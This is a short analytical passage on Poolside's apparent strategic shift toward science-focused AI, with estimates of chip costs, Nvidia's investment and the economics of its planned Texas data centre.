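Poolside's founders wrote in their August letter that they were "not ready to share the updated vision", but the letter suggests a focus on science. They divide valuable problems into those that need only intelligence, such as software and accounting, and those that also need real-world experiments, such as curing cancer. TNW reports that they expect open models to make the first kind cheap to solve and think the value will lie in the second.

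The two kinds of problem overlap more than that suggests, because a better model can choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. But a trial on patients takes years whoever designs it, so the founders are probably right that intelligence alone won't be enough.

Science would be a big change for a company that sold coding tools to governments and may have lost most of its researchers. Nvidia's $1 billion would buy Poolside 20,000 chips at $50,000 each, the price implied by the cluster it lost. That is the upper end of what Poolside thought it needed to rival the best models in 2026, so it may now be able to afford enough chips but have too few researchers to use them.

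TNW's account of the letter names no other licensee for the Model Factory.

Poolside Infrastructure Company, which is building the Texas data centre, appointed a chief executive about two months before the deal and a chief financial officer in the week of the deal, so the project was still going ahead in August. If the site reaches its planned 1.2 gigawatts and Nvidia supplies all the computing, Nvidia would sell about $48 billion of equipment at $40 billion per gigawatt, about five times the extra sales it needs to pay for the Poolside deal. But the $6 billion fee goes to Poolside's shareholders, so the infrastructure company would still have to find tenants or lenders to pay for the chips.
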